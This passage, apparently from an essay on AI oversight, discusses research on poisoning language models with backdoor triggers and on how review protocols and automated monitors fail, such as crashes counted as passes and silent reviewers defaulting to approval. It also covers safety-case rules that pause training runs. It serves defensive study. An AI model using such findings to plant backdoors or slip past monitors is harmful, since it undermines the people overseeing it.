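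The researchers found the same pattern when they trained existing models further. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether a given number of bad examples succeeded. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, notes that the 2025 International AI Safety Report treated this work as evidence against the intuition that larger datasets dilute the risk.

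Adding judges to a panel reduces the influence of a single bad judge, but adding clean documents doesn't reduce the influence of bad ones. This is probably because the judges all vote on the same case, while most clean documents have nothing to do with the phrase that triggers the backdoor, so they don't counteract the bad documents. The same could happen with human feedback. If only a few careless people have rated answers about a rare disease, a million ratings of cooking advice won't correct their mistakes.

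These results are limited to models of at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and to simple behaviours that were easy to measure. The researchers did not put the models through the realistic later training a developer would do before release. In one smaller experiment, more training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. Designing the attack took some knowledge, but repeating it would not, so the attacker is closer to a scripted adversary than to a zero-skill one.

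### Noise, later training and clean data that makes things worse

Dilution works much better against random damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how randomly corrupted text affects a model's general ability to predict normal text. They found that the damage approximately followed

damage = C × εᵃ

where ε is the bad share of the data, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If the amount of bad text stays fixed while the clean data grows, ε falls and so does the damage. If a is 1, ten times as much data means about a tenth of the damage. If a is 0.5, the damage falls only to about a third. If the bad text grows as fast as the rest, ε stays the same and more data brings no benefit from dilution.

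The same was true of votes on Chatbot Arena, where larger numbers protect better against careless voters than against hostile ones.

Later work has filled some of the gaps that Souly and colleagues left. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor could survive a full course of clean later training and that its effect grew as models increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained all the models on the same amount of data, so this growth reflects the size of the model and not of the dataset. In one run, 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens (word fragments) still affected 1.4% of prompts.

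Adding clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) gave a model 5,000 bad examples meant to make it answer in German when a prompt contained a certain name. On their own, the examples had no effect. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of a similar kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared, and never when it didn't.

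Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provided a contrast, which helped the model connect the unusual behaviour with the name instead of with the task as a whole. Unrelated clean data weakened the effect, and the effect still required a minimum number of bad examples. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest when 30% were bad and disappeared when all or none were.

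A developer who tested only the 5,000 examples would have concluded that they were harmless. Similarly, a protocol's reviewer, voting rule and deadline can each pass a separate test and still fail together, so developers have to test the whole protocol.

### What greater capability does fix

Greater capability often improves oversight. In all four of Engels and colleagues' games, overseers with greater general ability did better. In the ETH Zurich experiment, groups using the larger model reached valid agreement far more often than groups using the smaller one. Debate also seems to need a judge with some minimum level of capability.

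Many of the failures in these cases come from honest participants' mistakes, which more capable participants make less often. Greater capability helps less when failures have other causes. For example, when a separate program inserted errors into one agent's messages, upgrading the agents barely reduced the damage. A bigger gap in capability reduced the advantage of speaking first in a debate but didn't remove it, and newer AI judges still share many errors with each other.

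Adding participants helps when their errors are independent, but correlated errors limit how many independent votes a panel is equivalent to, however many members it has. Larger groups of agents also agreed less often than small ones.

Stronger models could also help indirectly, by finding faults in a protocol's rules. A capable model can read the rules and check what happens if somebody never answers or if two deadlines conflict, but people would still have to change the rules.

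### Finding structural faults early

Another reply is that structural faults are easier to find and fix. A weakness that takes great skill to exploit may stay hidden until a model with that skill exists, and by then the model may already be in use. A developer can already find a weakness that takes no skill to exploit by testing the protocol with a participant that stays silent or answers at random. If the fault makes the protocol fail in 10% of independent runs, 29 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The developer can then change the rule, which by definition removes a structural fault.

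This is a strong reply and a good reason to test for structural faults first. Removing the faults that anyone could trigger also makes arguments from inability more useful, because the remaining failures are more likely to require an ability that tests can measure.

However, easy tests protect a protocol only if somebody runs them. Google's framework requires an assessment of how well safeguards work once a model reaches one of the framework's capability levels. A faulty protocol around a weaker model could therefore go unassessed, although the framework doesn't prevent developers from checking earlier. Random tests also miss attacks that are simple but very specific, and each change to a protocol's rules can introduce a new fault.

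### Blocking, noise and wrong approvals

Unskilled adversaries may not be very dangerous, because they mostly block decisions or add noise, and steering a protocol towards a particular bad outcome usually takes more skill. There is good evidence for this. In the ETH Zurich experiment, groups usually ran out of time instead of settling on a wrong number, even though the adversaries were language models told to cause trouble. Random votes on Chatbot Arena moved some models up and others down. Randomly corrupted text makes a model generally worse but doesn't give it a chosen behaviour.

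But oversight can wrongly approve something even when no one is trying to make it do so. In the earlier example, where four of five reviewers must vote to reject bad work, one silent reviewer roughly quadruples the share of bad work that goes ahead, because the rule counts a missing vote as a vote to approve.

The same thing happens when ordinary submissions flood a review queue and unchecked work goes through, or when a case times out and is approved by default. In the committee that can stop a process only by unanimous vote, blocking the decision is itself the dangerous outcome. Noise can also be enough, because a reviewer who makes independent errors and allows unlimited attempts will eventually pass bad work by chance.

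A more capable overseer may not help much in these cases. Suppose an automated monitor crashes on 3% of cases, and the system records each crash as a pass. If the monitor misses a share m of the bad work it does examine, the total share that gets through is

0.03 + 0.97 × m

Improving the monitor so that m falls from 10% to 1% reduces the total from 12.7% to 4.0%, but even a perfect monitor would let 3% of bad work through. If the system instead held the crashed cases for review, a perfect monitor would let no bad work through automatically, but the system would also delay 3% of good work.

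These examples show that wrong approvals can happen without steering, but not how often they happen in practice. That depends on how many real protocols treat silence, crashes and missed deadlines as permission to continue. Developers could find out by listing what their protocols do in each case.

OpenAI has chosen the opposite default for part of its training process. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error with rewards) continues. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 on the guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. Each senior leader who reviews the documentation can veto the run, and someone from another team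 has to look for flaws in the argument and write a report on them.

Under these rules, a person who misses an alert delays the training instead of letting it continue. A leader who always objects could stop it entirely, but that is probably an acceptable risk when a pause mainly means lost time and money. However, the automatic pause starts with an alert, and there may be no alert if the monitor crashes or shares a blind spot with the model it is watching. Under the guidelines, monitors should catch as many known problems as possible, but a developer would also need a rule that pauses training when the monitor stops responding.
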